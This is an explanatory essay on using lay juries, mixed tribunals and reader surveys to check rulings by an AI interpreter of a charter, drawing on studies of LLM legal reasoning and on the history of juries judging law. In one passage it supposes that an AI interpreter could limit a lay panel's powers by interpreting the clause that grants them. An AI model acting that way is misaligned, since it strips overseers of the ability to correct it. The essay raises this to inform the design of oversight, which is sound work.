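# Lay Juries and Mixed Tribunals as Checks on Machine Legal Rulings

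## What lay people would be asked to check

A founding charter is a fixed text, such as a constitution, that sets the basic rules later rulings must follow. In most countries, judges decide what those rules require when a dispute comes up. An AI interpreter is an AI system that would have the authority to make those decisions instead. Lay reviewers, people without legal training, would check that authority by approving or rejecting the system's rulings. Juries and other lay bodies have long done comparable work in human courts, and most of the evidence on how well lay people do it comes from there.

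For states the arrangement is still hypothetical, but AI companies already have something close to it. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, describe how Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document of intended values and behaviour, called Claude's Constitution and the Model Spec respectively, and use it to train their models. The model then has to apply this general text to requests that its drafters never foresaw, which is largely why Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, treats AI models as close analogues of judges. McMullan and Frazier point out that, unlike legal constitutions, these documents did not come from a democratic process, and no external, independent body settles conflicts over what they mean. A company that writes the text, trains the interpreter and grades the results is judging its own case, which is itself a reason to involve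 outsiders.

### How well AI applies law

Another possible reason for a check, that the machine would get the law wrong, is now much weaker. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. In the case, which is based on a real one from the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal, a trial court has convicted a senior military figure of aiding and abetting atrocities. The question on appeal is whether the law requires that his help was "specifically directed" at the crimes. The experimenters gave some judges a precedent that supported the conviction and others one that supported reversal. They also varied the defendant, who was either a remorseful man who had gone on to work for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who had ridiculed the tribunal, a difference that should not matter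 in law.

GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. Its decisions depended on the precedent and barely on the defendant's character. The judges showed the opposite pattern. When precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time and the judges did so about 40% of the time. Three judges also wrote reasons that contradicted their decisions, which GPT-4o never did. However, a precedent for reversal lowered GPT-4o's rate of upholding convictions by only 22 percentage points, and Posner and Saran suspect that it tends to affirm whatever the lower court decided.

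Later models apply the law more strictly. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment by Klerman and Spamann on a much duller case, a car accident in which the only question is whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs the damages. Kansas capped the relevant damages at $250,000, while Nebraska would let the injured woman have the full $750,000. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. The 61 federal judges who had been given the same file were right 52% of the time, about the same as chance. They seem to have disliked the cap, since 31% applied Kansas law when 46% should have.

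That comparison makes the machines look somewhat better than they should. Some of the judges worked under a South Dakota test that weighs several connections between a case and a state, and Posner and Saran think a judge could lawfully decide either way under it. Others had no such latitude, because Wyoming's rule is simply to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Under that rule, only a third of the judges applied Kansas law to a Kansas accident when the plaintiff was the sympathetic party, though the figure is rough because it covers only a handful of people.

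Legal academics also seem to rate AI explanations highly. Stanford University (2026) reported a blind test in which law professors compared AI answers for contract law courses with answers by other professors. They preferred the AI answers in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons.

A stricter judge may not be a better one. In the war crimes case, GPT-4o decided much as a group of law students had. Both followed precedent more closely than federal judges did, but Posner and Saran doubt that this makes students better judges. They argue that a judge who occasionally bends a rule spares the public absurd or unpopular results. Humans do appear to strike that kind of balance where models do not. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with lay people and legal professionals over about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow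 the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. An AI interpreter like these, told to follow its charter, would probably issue a fair number of rulings that are correct but unpopular.

### Where the judgment goes

In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden argue that interpreting a constitution takes moral and political judgment, which can move from one decision-maker or stage of the process to another but does not go away. They call this the "law of conservation of judgment", and they object to the idea that a machine can simply read the answer from the text.

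Coan and Surden's plainest example comes from *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), a shorter version of their argument. The Third Amendment to the US Constitution forbids quartering a soldier in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent. The question was whether it also stops a state governor from moving in uninvited. ChatGPT answered no, because a governor is not a soldier. Claude answered yes, because the amendment protects homes against the government in general. Neither answer is plainly wrong, since the first rests on the amendment's literal wording and the second on its purpose. A judge who consulted only one system would not have noticed that there was a choice between these readings.

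Coan and Surden also gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus two Supreme Court disputes, one over abortion and one over affirmative action in university admissions. Without instructions on method, both models followed precedent and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. When told to apply originalism, the doctrine that a constitution keeps the meaning it had at its adoption, both overruled those precedents. When Coan and Surden replied with counterarguments that any first-year law student could produce, the models reversed their decisions in every case.

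Those models are old, but newer ones still have some of the same trouble. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advocates argued before AI judges. Every judge model could be persuaded to some extent, and the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time. Good lawyers also win more often before human judges, but the result does mean that a machine's ruling depends partly on who argued the case. The choice of model can also largely determine the answer. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* compares five AI systems' advice on whether someone should break a contract when a better deal comes along and damages would make the other side whole. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breach every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases.

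GPT-5's perfect score on the accident case is consistent with this. Klerman and Spamann wrote the answer key used to score it, and Posner and Saran are not sure the key is right for South Dakota. So here, too, some of the judgment was exercised outside the ruling, in writing the key. A rule as clear-cut as Wyoming's requires little judgment, so it makes sense to call a ruling under it right or wrong. But when a clause is open to interpretation, the contestable choice may be made before the ruling, in choosing the model or wording an instruction, and a panel of lay reviewers who see only the ruling will miss it.

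### Fidelity and acceptability

A ruling has fidelity if it follows from the charter's text, whether or not anyone likes the result, and acceptability if the people asked are willing to live with it. Rulings often have both, which makes it hard to tell which of the two a reviewer has judged.

Suppose the charter requires officials to hear every resident in person before they withdraw a benefit. An agency cuts off two people by letter, without a hearing. One is a widow who has done nothing wrong. The other is a known fraudster. Both appeal to the AI interpreter, which can either restore the benefit or uphold the cut. That makes four possible rulings:

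| Ruling | Faithful? | Liked? | A reviewer who tracks fidelity | A reviewer who tracks acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the widow's benefit | Yes | Yes | Approves | Approves |
| Restore the fraudster's benefit | Yes | No | Approves | Rejects |
| Uphold the fraudster's cut | No | Yes | Rejects | Approves |
| Uphold the widow's cut | No | No | Rejects | Rejects |

The widow's case reveals nothing about the reviewer. Someone who checks the charter and someone who goes by sympathy both want her to have her money back. Only the fraudster's case separates them, because there the charter and the reviewer's feelings pull in different directions. A panel could therefore agree with the correct answer in case after case and still have no grip on the charter at all, if the cases were all like the widow's. (Outcome agreement, a match between a ruling's result and the result the reviewer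 would have chosen, is the thing to watch for in the experiments that come later.)

The table simplifies in two places. First, it treats disliking a ruling as refusing to live with it. A reviewer may hate to see the fraudster win but accept the ruling anyway, since the next letter could come to anyone. That reviewer finds the ruling both faithful and acceptable, so their approval doesn't show which of the two they were judging. Second, the table uses a clause that is easy to apply. If the letter were a video call, reviewers could disagree about which ruling is faithful. A literal reader might insist that the official and the resident sit in the same room, while a reader who looks to the purpose might be content if the resident can answer back. A reviewer who rejects a ruling on the video call may have read the charter carefully and interpreted it differently.

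### Who does this kind of work already

A jury is a group of ordinary citizens who decide a case apart from the professional judge. Most jury systems today draw them at random from the local population. In a criminal trial, the jurors decide whether the defendant is guilty, and their verdict is normally binding, but in South Korea juries only advise and the judge makes the final decision. Juries in the English tradition don't give reasons for their verdicts, but Spain requires them. In the early years of the Spanish jury, judges found the reasons insufficient in nearly half the cases, according to Kutnjak Ivković, Diamond and colleagues in *Juries, Lay Judges, and Mixed Courts*.

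In a mixed tribunal, lay people and professional judges deliberate and vote together, and their joint decision is the court's decision. The lay members, called lay assessors or lay judges, sit for a single trial in some countries, such as Japan, and for a fixed term in others, such as Germany. Japan seats six lay judges with three professionals and decides by a majority that must include at least one professional. The Argentine province of Córdoba seats eight with three, so the lay members could outvote the professionals, though Kutnjak Ivković and colleagues note that they almost never do.

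A civilian review board is a group of people from outside the police who examine complaints against officers. In the United States, a mayor or city council usually appoints them. They decide whether an officer broke the rules, often after the police have investigated the complaint and reached their own conclusion. This makes their job closer than a juror's to reviewing someone else's ruling. Many boards can only recommend discipline, and the police chief makes the decision.

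A citizens' assembly is a larger group, often of about a hundred people, that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Organisers usually choose members by lottery (sortition), often adjusted so that the group resembles the population. The recommendations go to a parliament or government, which can generally ignore them. Assemblies mostly discuss what the law should be, whereas people checking an AI interpreter would need to ask what the charter already requires.

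*Judgment by Peers* (Hans, Diamond and colleagues, 2024) puts the share of countries that use lay people to decide criminal cases at almost two-thirds. That figure includes lay magistrates and lay courts as well as juries and mixed tribunals. Lay magistrates decide minor cases alone or in small groups. In England and Wales, they and professional district judges together handle about 98% of criminal cases. Lay courts usually operate outside the ordinary legal system. Rwanda's government revived a traditional form of them, the gacaca courts, to try suspects after the 1994 genocide, and roughly 250,000 lay people became judges there. Eight of Argentina's 23 provinces passed laws for all-lay juries within a decade, while other countries have reduced or abolished lay participation.

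### Law and fact

Lawyers divide what a court decides into questions of fact, about what happened, and questions of law, about what the rules require. For example, whether the agency sent the fraudster a letter is a question of fact, while whether a letter can count as hearing him in person is a question of law. Early English juries settled both. Kutnjak Ivković and colleagues recount that law-trained judges later began to separate them, keeping questions of law for themselves and leaving questions of fact to the jurors. The separation has never been complete, because a jury that returns only a verdict of "guilty" has applied the law to the facts without explaining how.

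Fidelity to a charter is a question of law. This limits what the modern jury's record can prove, since a panel that is good at deciding which witness to believe is not necessarily good at deciding what a clause requires. Four views still give lay people a part in deciding such questions. The first holds that ordinary readers fix what a charter means, because its meaning is its ordinary meaning, or what the text conveys to competent speakers without legal training. The second holds that juries have a right of law-finding, which is to decide what the law is as well as what happened. The third defends jury nullification, in which jurors acquit a defendant they believe guilty because they reject the law or its use in the case, and sees lay people as giving or refusing the community's consent. The fourth favors mixed tribunals because lay people do this work best beside professionals, who can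 tell them what the law is while they deliberate.

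## Ordinary readers as judges of what a charter means

If ordinary readers fix a charter's meaning, lay reviewers have a strong claim to check an AI interpreter, even without any historic right of juries to judge law. On this view, people who write a charter address it to the public who will live under it, so the text means what that public understands by it. Nobody can question the whole public, but a sample is good evidence of how the rest would answer. If all of this holds, the lay reviewers' shared reading makes an answer right, so they are not amateur lawyers who might get it wrong.

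Most American judges already presume that legal words carry their ordinary meaning. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, in *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside*, explain that the usual justification is fair notice, the idea that people should be able to read a law, understand it and rely on it. A rival approach looks to the people who write the laws, and two scholars surveyed 137 congressional staffers to find out which rules of interpretation they had in mind when drafting. Defenders of ordinary meaning reply that the words should be read as someone outside Congress would understand them. At a Supreme Court hearing about automated phone calls, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that polling 100 ordinary speakers of English might be the most useful way to settle such questions of meaning.

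### Polling readers on real disputes

Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, ran something close to that poll 180 times, using questions from real cases in which a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning of a statute, contract, will or similar text. In most of these cases, the judge had relied on one canon, a rule of thumb about language, and passed over another that supported the opposite reading. In 1950 the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn complained that canons come in opposing pairs, and critics have said ever since that judges pick the one that suits them.

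One of the cases, from Virginia, concerned whether a law against letting any horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep or goat run loose on enclosed land also forbade letting a turkey loose. Participants answered yes or no, stated how sure they were, and guessed how many other people would agree with them. The 4,533 non-lawyers resembled the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Another 2,373 participants were lawyers. Each person answered eight questions, so on average at least 100 people from each group read every dispute.

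| | Non-lawyers | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share choosing the more popular reading | 74.7% | 77.3% |
| Disputes in which at least two-thirds agreed | 127 of 180 | 132 of 180 |
| Disputes in which the court chose the more popular reading | 139 of 180 | 143 of 180 |
| Disputes in which the best AI model chose it | 140 of 180 (GPT-4) | 140 of 180 (o3) |

A majority on a yes-or-no question can't be below 50%, so the lay figure of 74.7% is about halfway between an even split and unanimity. If judges used canons only to justify their preferences, as in Llewellyn's picture, they should have matched the popular reading about half the time, but they matched it in nearly four cases out of five. Martínez concludes that judges who claim to follow the plain meaning are mostly sincere, though they make mistakes.

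Lawyers and non-lawyers preferred the same reading in 146 of the 180 disputes. In the other 34, a lay panel and a panel of lawyers would have reached opposite verdicts on the same ruling, and under the theory of ordinary meaning the lay panel would be right. Judges probably favor the lawyers' reading. In disputes with a clear majority, lawyers correctly predicted the majority reading among other lawyers 78% of the time, but among non-lawyers only 56% of the time, which is not much better than chance. People with legal training are therefore not a reliable source on how the public reads.

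A single lay reviewer is not reliable either. The non-lawyers were on average 86.5% certain of their own reading, although a quarter of their answers were in the minority. Adding readers helps a lot. If 75% of the public reads a clause one way, one reader picked at random has a 75% chance of reporting that reading, while the majority of 11 readers who answer separately has about a 97% chance. If the public splits 60–40, the majority of 11 matches it only about 75% of the time, and it takes roughly 100 readers to reach 98%. Roberts's number was sensible. Requiring unanimity would be impractical, since even in the 75% case all 11 would agree only about 4% of the time without discussion.

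None of the participants saw a ruling, and hardly any of the questions gave them a side to favor. That is probably part of why politics mattered so little. Most Democrats and most Republicans chose the same reading in 94% of the disputes. Martínez also repeated the study with added check questions on which the right reading plausibly ran against what participants wanted, and got much the same results. But a dispute over a loose turkey gives people less reason to resist the correct reading than a ruling that restores a known fraudster's benefit. The study shows that lay people can read a clause and apply it to facts when nobody asks whether they like the result. The natural way to use that ability is to give a panel the clause and the facts, collect its answers, and only then compare them with the machine's ruling. Martínez didn't test panels that start from the ruling and vote to approve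 or reject it.

### How people read rules without training

Readers who agree this often must share some habits. Tobia and colleagues looked for them by giving short invented rules to about 4,500 Americans and, in a second study, to 122 law students who had not yet taken a course on legislation. Some lay participants read each rule as a law and others as an everyday rule. A third group read a version with nonsense words, such as a ban on people who "jiman patols", to check that the answers did not depend on the topic.

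Many canons matched how untrained people read. Most readers took "his" to include women and took a ban on setting off "rockets" to cover a single rocket. They read "may" as permission and "shall" as a duty. When a law listed "gin, bourbon, vodka, rum, and other beverages", 70% thought the last two words covered only alcoholic drinks, and 62% thought a law on "records, documents, or tangible objects" did not cover a fish.

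Other canons, such as the rule of the last antecedent, had no such support. That rule attaches a qualifying phrase to the nearest item in a list, so if a sign lets people park "cars, mopeds, and trucks on weekends", the weekend restriction would apply only to trucks. Most people applied it to all three, and adding a comma before "on weekends" made no difference.

Tobia and colleagues call the general pattern anti-literalism, because readers stretch or shrink words to fit their surroundings. This differs somewhat from following a rule's purpose. Someone can limit "other beverages" to alcohol by looking at the rest of the list, without any theory of why the law exists. In the example that comes closest to testing purpose, a rule forbids entering restaurants with dogs or cats, and Jim walks in with a pet rabbit. The words don't cover rabbits, but a reader who assumes the rule is about hygiene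 would probably keep the rabbit out. Only 36% of people took the everyday version to ban only dogs and cats, compared with 52% when the same sentence was a law.

People may therefore stick closer to the wording when they believe they are reading a law, although one example about a rabbit is weak evidence. It also fits badly with the results from real disputes. When courts had drawn the same inference from a list, as in the turkey case, an average of 82% of Martínez's lay readers agreed with them. When courts had used the canon behind the drinks example to narrow a general term, only 39% of lay readers agreed.

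The likely reason is that people don't sue over easy questions, such as whether orange juice belongs on a list of spirits. The cases that reach a court are the ones in which a rule of thumb gives a doubtful answer, and an AI interpreter would have to decide those same cases. So a list of approved rules of thumb can't replace asking readers about the actual clause and facts.

Neither study told people a rule's purpose and then gave them a case where the wording conflicted with it, which would be a cleaner test. On this evidence, a panel's answer about the video-call hearing might depend on whether the question mentioned a law and whether it was about what the words cover or what they are meant to achieve.

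### Clauses that ordinary readers cannot settle

Drafters do not write every line of a charter for the public. The US Constitution forbids "ex post facto" laws, Latin for "after the fact". A reader who looked up the translation would think the clause bans every retroactive law, including a retroactive tax. Since 1798, the Supreme Court has read it as banning only retroactive criminal laws, which is how many lawyers of the time used the phrase. Some scholars whom Tobia and colleagues cite argue that the whole Constitution is written in the language of the law.

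Martínez's results provide little evidence about clauses like this one, because the study left out disputes that needed a lot of background knowledge, such as complicated tax and bankruptcy cases. It also dropped the 13.8% of non-lawyers who failed a comprehension check, though a panel drawn by lot would include people like them.

A defender of ordinary meaning can answer that competent speakers defer to experts on technical words. Most people use "arthritis" to mean whatever doctors mean by it, without being able to define it. This answer keeps the theory consistent, but the panel would then need a lawyer to explain the term and would have no way to tell whether the explanation was right.

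The assumption about the audience is even weaker for Claude's Constitution and the Model Spec, since their readers include models as well as the public. If a phrase has acquired a special meaning during a model's training, it isn't obvious that the public's reading should prevail.

The quarter of readers who dissent are a problem for the argument from fair notice. If a clause binds people because they could read and understand it, many of them had no real warning of what a court would hold. In 53 of the 180 disputes, fewer than two-thirds of non-lawyers agreed on a reading. It makes more sense to consider the size of the split than to treat any majority as the answer. If 90% of readers reject the machine's reading of a non-technical clause, the ruling is probably unfaithful, but if 55% reject it, the wording leaves the question open and the machine has only chosen one of the available readings.

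Broad clauses raise a different problem, because two people can agree on what "cruel" means and still disagree about whether it is cruel to imprison a 16-year-old for life. Their disagreement is moral, so a larger survey or a better dictionary won't resolve it. Reviewers who have to apply such a word will report what they find acceptable rather than what is faithful to the text, and no one will notice the switch. The high agreement in Martínez's study doesn't show that reviewers would agree on broad clauses, since every case in it was one where a judge had called the text plain. Martínez warns that disputes over texts that courts consider ambiguous might be very different.

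Since 1958 the US Supreme Court has judged whether a punishment is "cruel" by "evolving standards of decency", so the meaning of the constitutional ban depends partly on what the public finds acceptable. A lay panel's view of what is acceptable could therefore be useful evidence of whether a ruling is faithful to that ban.

The same approach is dangerous for the word "equal". Constitutions promise equal treatment largely to protect minorities from majorities. In 1896 the Supreme Court held that segregated railway carriages did not violate the promise of equal protection, and most voters at the time may well have agreed. If a majority of readers decides what such a clause means, the clause no longer restrains the majority. Better sampling does not answer this objection, which applies to the very clauses people most want a charter for.

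### When the language changes

The US Constitution obliges the federal government to protect the states against "domestic violence", which in the eighteenth century meant riots and uprisings. A panel today would think of abuse in the home. Smaller shifts, such as the change in how people use "they", are easier to miss. Grammarians used to reject the word for a single person, but Tobia and colleagues cite recent studies in which readers accept it and take it to include people who are neither men nor women. Martínez excluded very old provisions because modern readers would be a poor guide to what the words meant at the time.

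The value of asking a panel of living readers depends on whose understanding of the charter counts. Originalists hold that the founders' understanding governs, which would make living readers the wrong sample. If today's understanding governs instead, the panel is the right sample, but only the charter's wording is fixed, and its requirements can change without anyone voting to amend it.

Asking a machine doesn't avoid the difficulty of recovering historical meaning. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* that a model trained on a great deal of writing from 1791 may still not reflect it when asked what a word meant then. A model can also make claims about historical meaning without having been trained on any text from the period.

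The founders of a new charter could survey the public on a few hundred sample disputes at the time of adoption and keep the answers on file, an option nobody had in the eighteenth century. A later panel, or the interpreter itself, could then compare its reading with that of the first readers. The answers would not help with disputes that nobody had imagined, but they would at least show when the public's understanding of a clause had changed.

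### The dispute over asking a machine

Some judges have started consulting AI models about how the public uses words. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In a later case he asked three chatbots, ten times each, for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained". Newsom reasoned that the models have learned from enormous amounts of ordinary writing, and that a judge would find it harder to shop for a welcome answer among chatbots than among dictionaries.

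Waldon and colleagues think that judges should not put such questions to a chatbot at all. They gave Newsom's trampoline question to a small open model, which replied that the installation could be considered landscaping. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", the model replied that the installation was not typically landscaping. They took only one response to each wording and present the result as a proof of concept.

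Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein ran a similar test with 1,000 repetitions in *Generative Misinterpretation*. When they used Newsom's formal wording, GPT-3.5 answered yes 12% of the time and no 8%, and otherwise hedged. When they typed the question casually, starting with "whats landscaping mean?", it answered yes 7% of the time and no 42%. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and newer ones may well be more consistent.

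These findings are compatible with Martínez's, even though the models there matched the public about as often as courts did. A model can score well across 180 disputes even if many of its individual answers would change with different wording. Martínez's models also had more information, because each question contained the provision and the facts, whereas Newsom's question about "physically restrained" contained only the phrase. Memorised cases don't explain the success of Martínez's models, since they could seldom name the case behind a question.

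Context of this kind can decide whether a rule applies. Waldon and colleagues suggest that the familiar rule against vehicles in the park might cover canoes if the park is Madrid's Retiro, which has a large lake. They are also wary of surveys that ask people what a word means in the abstract.

A model can give the same answer every time and still measure the wrong thing, so Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that anyone who relies on one for linguistic meaning has to compare it with some accepted outside authority. They show how easily people can stop treating that authority as the standard. The lawyer Adam Unikowsky had Claude decide 37 Supreme Court cases, and it agreed with the Court in 27. Unikowsky then wrote that Claude's analysis was frequently more persuasive than the Court's. If the Court can be wrong whenever Claude disagrees with it, 27 out of 37 no longer measures Claude's accuracy.

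### A lay survey as a benchmark

A survey of readers can supply the missing standard, at least for clauses that do not depend on technical terms or moral judgment. Grimmelmann and colleagues describe a comparison of GPT-3.5 with an earlier survey by Tobia, in which 2,800 English speakers applied statutory terms. Three of the four ways of putting the questions to the model gave results that differed significantly from the public's, and without the survey nobody could have told which of the four to trust.

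The same could work for an AI interpreter. Organisers would take a ruling, remove the outcome and anything that makes the parties likeable or unlikeable, and give the clause and the facts to about 100 readers. They would use several wordings, in case readers are as sensitive to phrasing as the models are. The interpreter would also have to estimate how the readers would split, because its own answer doesn't show this. Martínez found that a model asked the same yes-or-no question repeatedly gave the same reply about 97% of the time, which makes the public look far more united than it is. Asking the model what percentage of readers would say yes cut the error roughly in half.

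Courts already have experience with such evidence. In American trademark disputes, lawyers regularly commission surveys of how consumers understand a brand name, and experts have developed detailed standards for running them. Judges still probe the wording of the questions, discount surveys they consider badly designed, and weigh the rest against other evidence. Grimmelmann and colleagues note that courts don't treat these surveys as conclusive even about what consumers think. A lay survey of a charter should have a similar status. A large majority against the machine's reading would be a good reason to reopen the ruling and demand an explanation, but it should not overturn the ruling automatically, since the clause might contain a term of art or protect a minority from that majority.

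A government could save money by having a model simulate the readers to pick out rulings that deserve a real survey. In disputes with a clear majority, GPT-4 predicted the lay reading 79% of the time, compared with 67% for lay people. Simulated readers can't replace the survey, because only real answers show how accurate the simulation is. Without them, nobody would find out if the simulator and the interpreter made the same mistake about a clause.

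## Early American juries that judged the law, and the case against them

A survey of readers is only evidence, so the interpreter would still make the final decision. Early American juries had more power. In many trials they decided what the law was as well as what had happened, sometimes against the judges' express advice, and leading lawyers defended this as a right. Judges took this power back over the nineteenth century, and their reasons are still the main ones for not letting lay people decide legal questions.

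### What the juries did

Colonial judges could not easily dictate the law to juries. Harrington, in *The Law-Finding Function of the American Jury*, explains that few of them had legal training and that most courts seated more than one judge. Every judge could address the jury, and their accounts of the law sometimes conflicted. The lawyers also argued the law to the jury, which might have heard four to six versions by the end of a trial and was free to choose among them.

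Some of the questions were technical. In a Pennsylvania land dispute of 1764, one side relied on a decree that a local court had issued after the Privy Council in London annulled the act creating the court, but before the news reached Pennsylvania. The judges told the jury that the act stayed in force until the news arrived, and the jury agreed. Jurors were less willing to follow the judges on debts. In one case they refused to award interest that the judges thought a debtor owed, and after the Revolution other juries struck out wartime interest, even where no statute allowed it.

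These juries returned general verdicts, which name the winner and give no reasons. The jurors who struck out the interest may have believed that the law excused people who couldn't pay in wartime, or they may just have felt sorry for the debtors. Their verdicts don't show whether they were judging fidelity or acceptability.

The jury owed its prestige mostly to political trials. In 1670 a London jury defied the judge's instructions and acquitted the Quakers William Penn and William Mead of unlawful assembly. The court fined the jurors, and one of them, Bushell, went to prison for not paying. Chief Justice Vaughan freed him, and the ruling became the classic protection for jurors who defy a judge. Colonial juries later made British customs law almost unenforceable, and one Massachusetts governor complained that a jury trial there was "only trying one illicit trader by his fellows".

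Thomas Jefferson thought that jurors should normally leave questions of law to the judges, but decide those questions themselves when public liberty was at stake or the judges might be biased. John Adams went further and thought it absurd for the law to oblige a juror to follow the court against his own judgment and conscience.

### Jay's charge and the people's constitution

The most famous statement of the right comes from *Georgia v. Brailsford* (1794), a dispute over a debt to a British creditor that the US Supreme Court, unusually, tried before a jury. Chief Justice John Jay told the jurors that the facts were agreed and that the judges were unanimous on the law. He reminded them of the "good old rule" that juries decide facts and courts decide law, but said they still had a right to decide both. He expected them to respect the court's opinion, since judges presumably know the law best.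 *State of Georgia v. Brailsford, et al*, a short commentary by Roland, who supports such juries, calls this the first Supreme Court case to recognise their right and duty to judge the law.

Justice Benjamin Curtis later suspected that the reporter had misquoted Jay, because the two halves of the charge seemed to contradict each other and he knew of no other court that gave juries this right in civil cases. Harlan repeated these doubts in *Sparf & Hansen v. U S* (1895), which settled the question for federal courts. The doubts seem overstated, since judges can advise jurors on the law and still leave the final decision to them, and Harrington's examples show that civil juries had worked this way for decades.

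Popular constitutionalists make the broader claim that the people who adopted a constitution keep the authority to interpret it. In the best-known statement of this view, *The People Themselves* (2004), Larry Kramer argues that Americans of the founding period expected to enforce their constitution themselves, through elections, petitions, protests and juries, and did not treat a court's reading as final. Popular constitutionalists reason that a constitution is the people's instruction to their officials, including judges, and that it can't restrain those officials if they have the final say on what it means, so the final say has to stay with the people.

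This applies to an AI interpreter at least as well as to a judge, but it doesn't show that twelve jurors can speak for the people. Around 1808 the lawyer Samuel Dexter told juries in Massachusetts that Congress's embargo on foreign trade was unconstitutional. The court instructed them that it was valid. According to Gray, who wrote the main dissent in *Sparf & Hansen v. U.S.*, the jurors acquitted despite clear evidence of a violation. Massachusetts depended on shipping, so they had good reason to hate the embargo whatever they thought of the Constitution.

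Some judges who accepted that juries could decide the law refused to let them decide whether a statute was constitutional. In 1800 the lawyer William Wirt argued to Justice Samuel Chase that since juries may consider the law, and the Constitution is law, juries may consider the Constitution. Chase had always held that criminal juries could decide the law, but he rejected Wirt's conclusion. He said that if a jury could strike down one statute it could strike down any of them, and people in one state would pay a federal tax that people in the next state ignored. Justice Henry Baldwin later told a jury that "what you declare constitutional to-day another jury may declare unconstitutional to-morrow".

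Gray doubted that this exception made sense, and it is hard to defend if an unconstitutional statute is no law at all. But it matters a great deal for a panel that would check an AI interpreter's rulings on a founding charter, because early practice supports lay judgment least on constitutional questions.

### How judges took the law back

Merchants wanted predictable courts. When a depression began in late 1784, creditors flooded the courts with suits, and juries often obstructed them. Judges responded by ordering new trials in civil cases when jurors ignored their instructions. Harrington finds that civil juries had lost nearly all their power over law by the 1820s. He also attributes this loss to better-trained judges and lawyers, and to verdicts becoming harder to predict once jurors no longer came from the same narrow circle of neighbours with shared beliefs.

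Criminal juries kept the power to judge the law for longer, because a court can't retry a defendant whom a jury has acquitted. Elected legislatures often took the juries' side. Pennsylvania's legislature removed a judge in 1803 for denying that juries could interpret the law. After the highest court in Massachusetts rejected the right, the legislature passed a statute in 1855 to restore it, but the court promptly interpreted the statute as changing nothing. The judges thus set the limits of a check on their own power. An AI interpreter could do the same to a lay panel if it interpreted the clause that gave the panel its powers.

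The judges had better arguments than this history might suggest. In 1835 Justice Joseph Story argued that everyone accused of a crime has a right to be tried under the fixed law of the land, not under whatever a particular jury takes the law to be. If the jury gets the law wrong, no court can find the mistake in a general verdict and correct it.

The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which many northerners thought monstrous, tested that argument. In *United States v. Morris* (1851), the federal circuit court in Massachusetts tried Robert Morris, a Black lawyer from Boston, for helping a man seized under the Act to escape. The defence wanted the jury to decide whether the Act was constitutional, but Curtis, who presided, refused to allow it. He pointed out that the Constitution requires judges, but not jurors, to swear to uphold it, and that a jury with this right could reverse the Supreme Court.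 The jury acquitted Morris and did not have to give its reasons.

### Juries in the South and in Utah

After the Civil War, local juries became an obstacle for people who had opposed slavery. Bressler (2011), in *Reconstruction and the Transformation of Jury Nullification*, reports that Texas prosecuted 500 white people for murdering Black people in 1865 and 1866, and all-white juries acquitted every one. The Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871 required jurors in cases under the Act to swear that they had never aided a conspiracy like the Klan's, and it let federal judges exclude jurors they thought complicit. In the South Carolina trials that followed, more than two-thirds of the trial jurors were Black, and the government won every case that did not end in a guilty plea.

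Few of the Texas jurors can have been applying an honest reading of the law. Bressler thinks Utah is a purer case. Congress banned polygamy in the territories in 1862, and Mormon juries would not indict or convict anyone for it. Many Mormons believed that Congress had no power over marriage in a territory, which was plausible until the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1879. In 1870, the House voted 94 to 32 to bar believers in polygamy from juries in polygamy trials. Utah's delegate, William Hooper, objected that a jury should give only verdicts that the whole community would agree to. The bill died in the Senate, but a similar rule became law in 1882.

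Bressler infers that the framers of the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, saw juries as finders of fact only, and that the amendment may therefore have ended whatever right the founders had recognised. This inference is somewhat stretched, because the rule about jurors' beliefs came fourteen years after the amendment, and a rule about who may sit on a jury doesn't settle what the jury may decide. The Utah trials are more useful as a warning that votes are poor evidence of jurors' reasons, since a juror who had studied the Constitution with care would have voted the same way as one who only wanted to protect his neighbours.

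### The killing on the Hesper

On the night of January 13, 1893, Maurice Fitzgerald, second mate of the American ship *Hesper*, was at the wheel in the Pacific. When the watch changed at midnight, he was missing. The crew found a lot of blood on the deck, a bloody broomstick and a wooden club. Nobody testified to seeing the attack, but other seamen described signs of a plot, and a sailor, Hans Hansen, confessed to the captain. A court in California tried Hansen together with Herman Sparf, another member of the watch.

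Murder is killing with malice, and it then carried the death penalty. Manslaughter is unlawful killing without malice. The defence asked the judge to tell the jurors that they could convict of manslaughter. He refused, and said that if the defendants had unlawfully killed Fitzgerald, nothing in the case could reduce the crime below murder. The jurors came back to ask about this, and one of them pressed the judge several times. He finally answered that they had the "physical power" to return manslaughter but that a jury should take its law from the court. The juror said this cleared up a misunderstanding. The jury convicted both men of murder, and the judge sentenced them to death.

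Harlan's opinion upheld the instruction. He found no evidence of manslaughter, so that verdict would only have let the jury lighten the punishment. He argued more broadly that law has to be the same for everyone and known in advance. If jurors could choose the law, people's lives and property would depend on the legal ideas of whichever twelve happened to sit, and even a Supreme Court ruling would not bind the jury at a retrial. He added that the rule also protects defendants, because a court can rescue someone whom a jury has convicted against the law only if the court decides the law.

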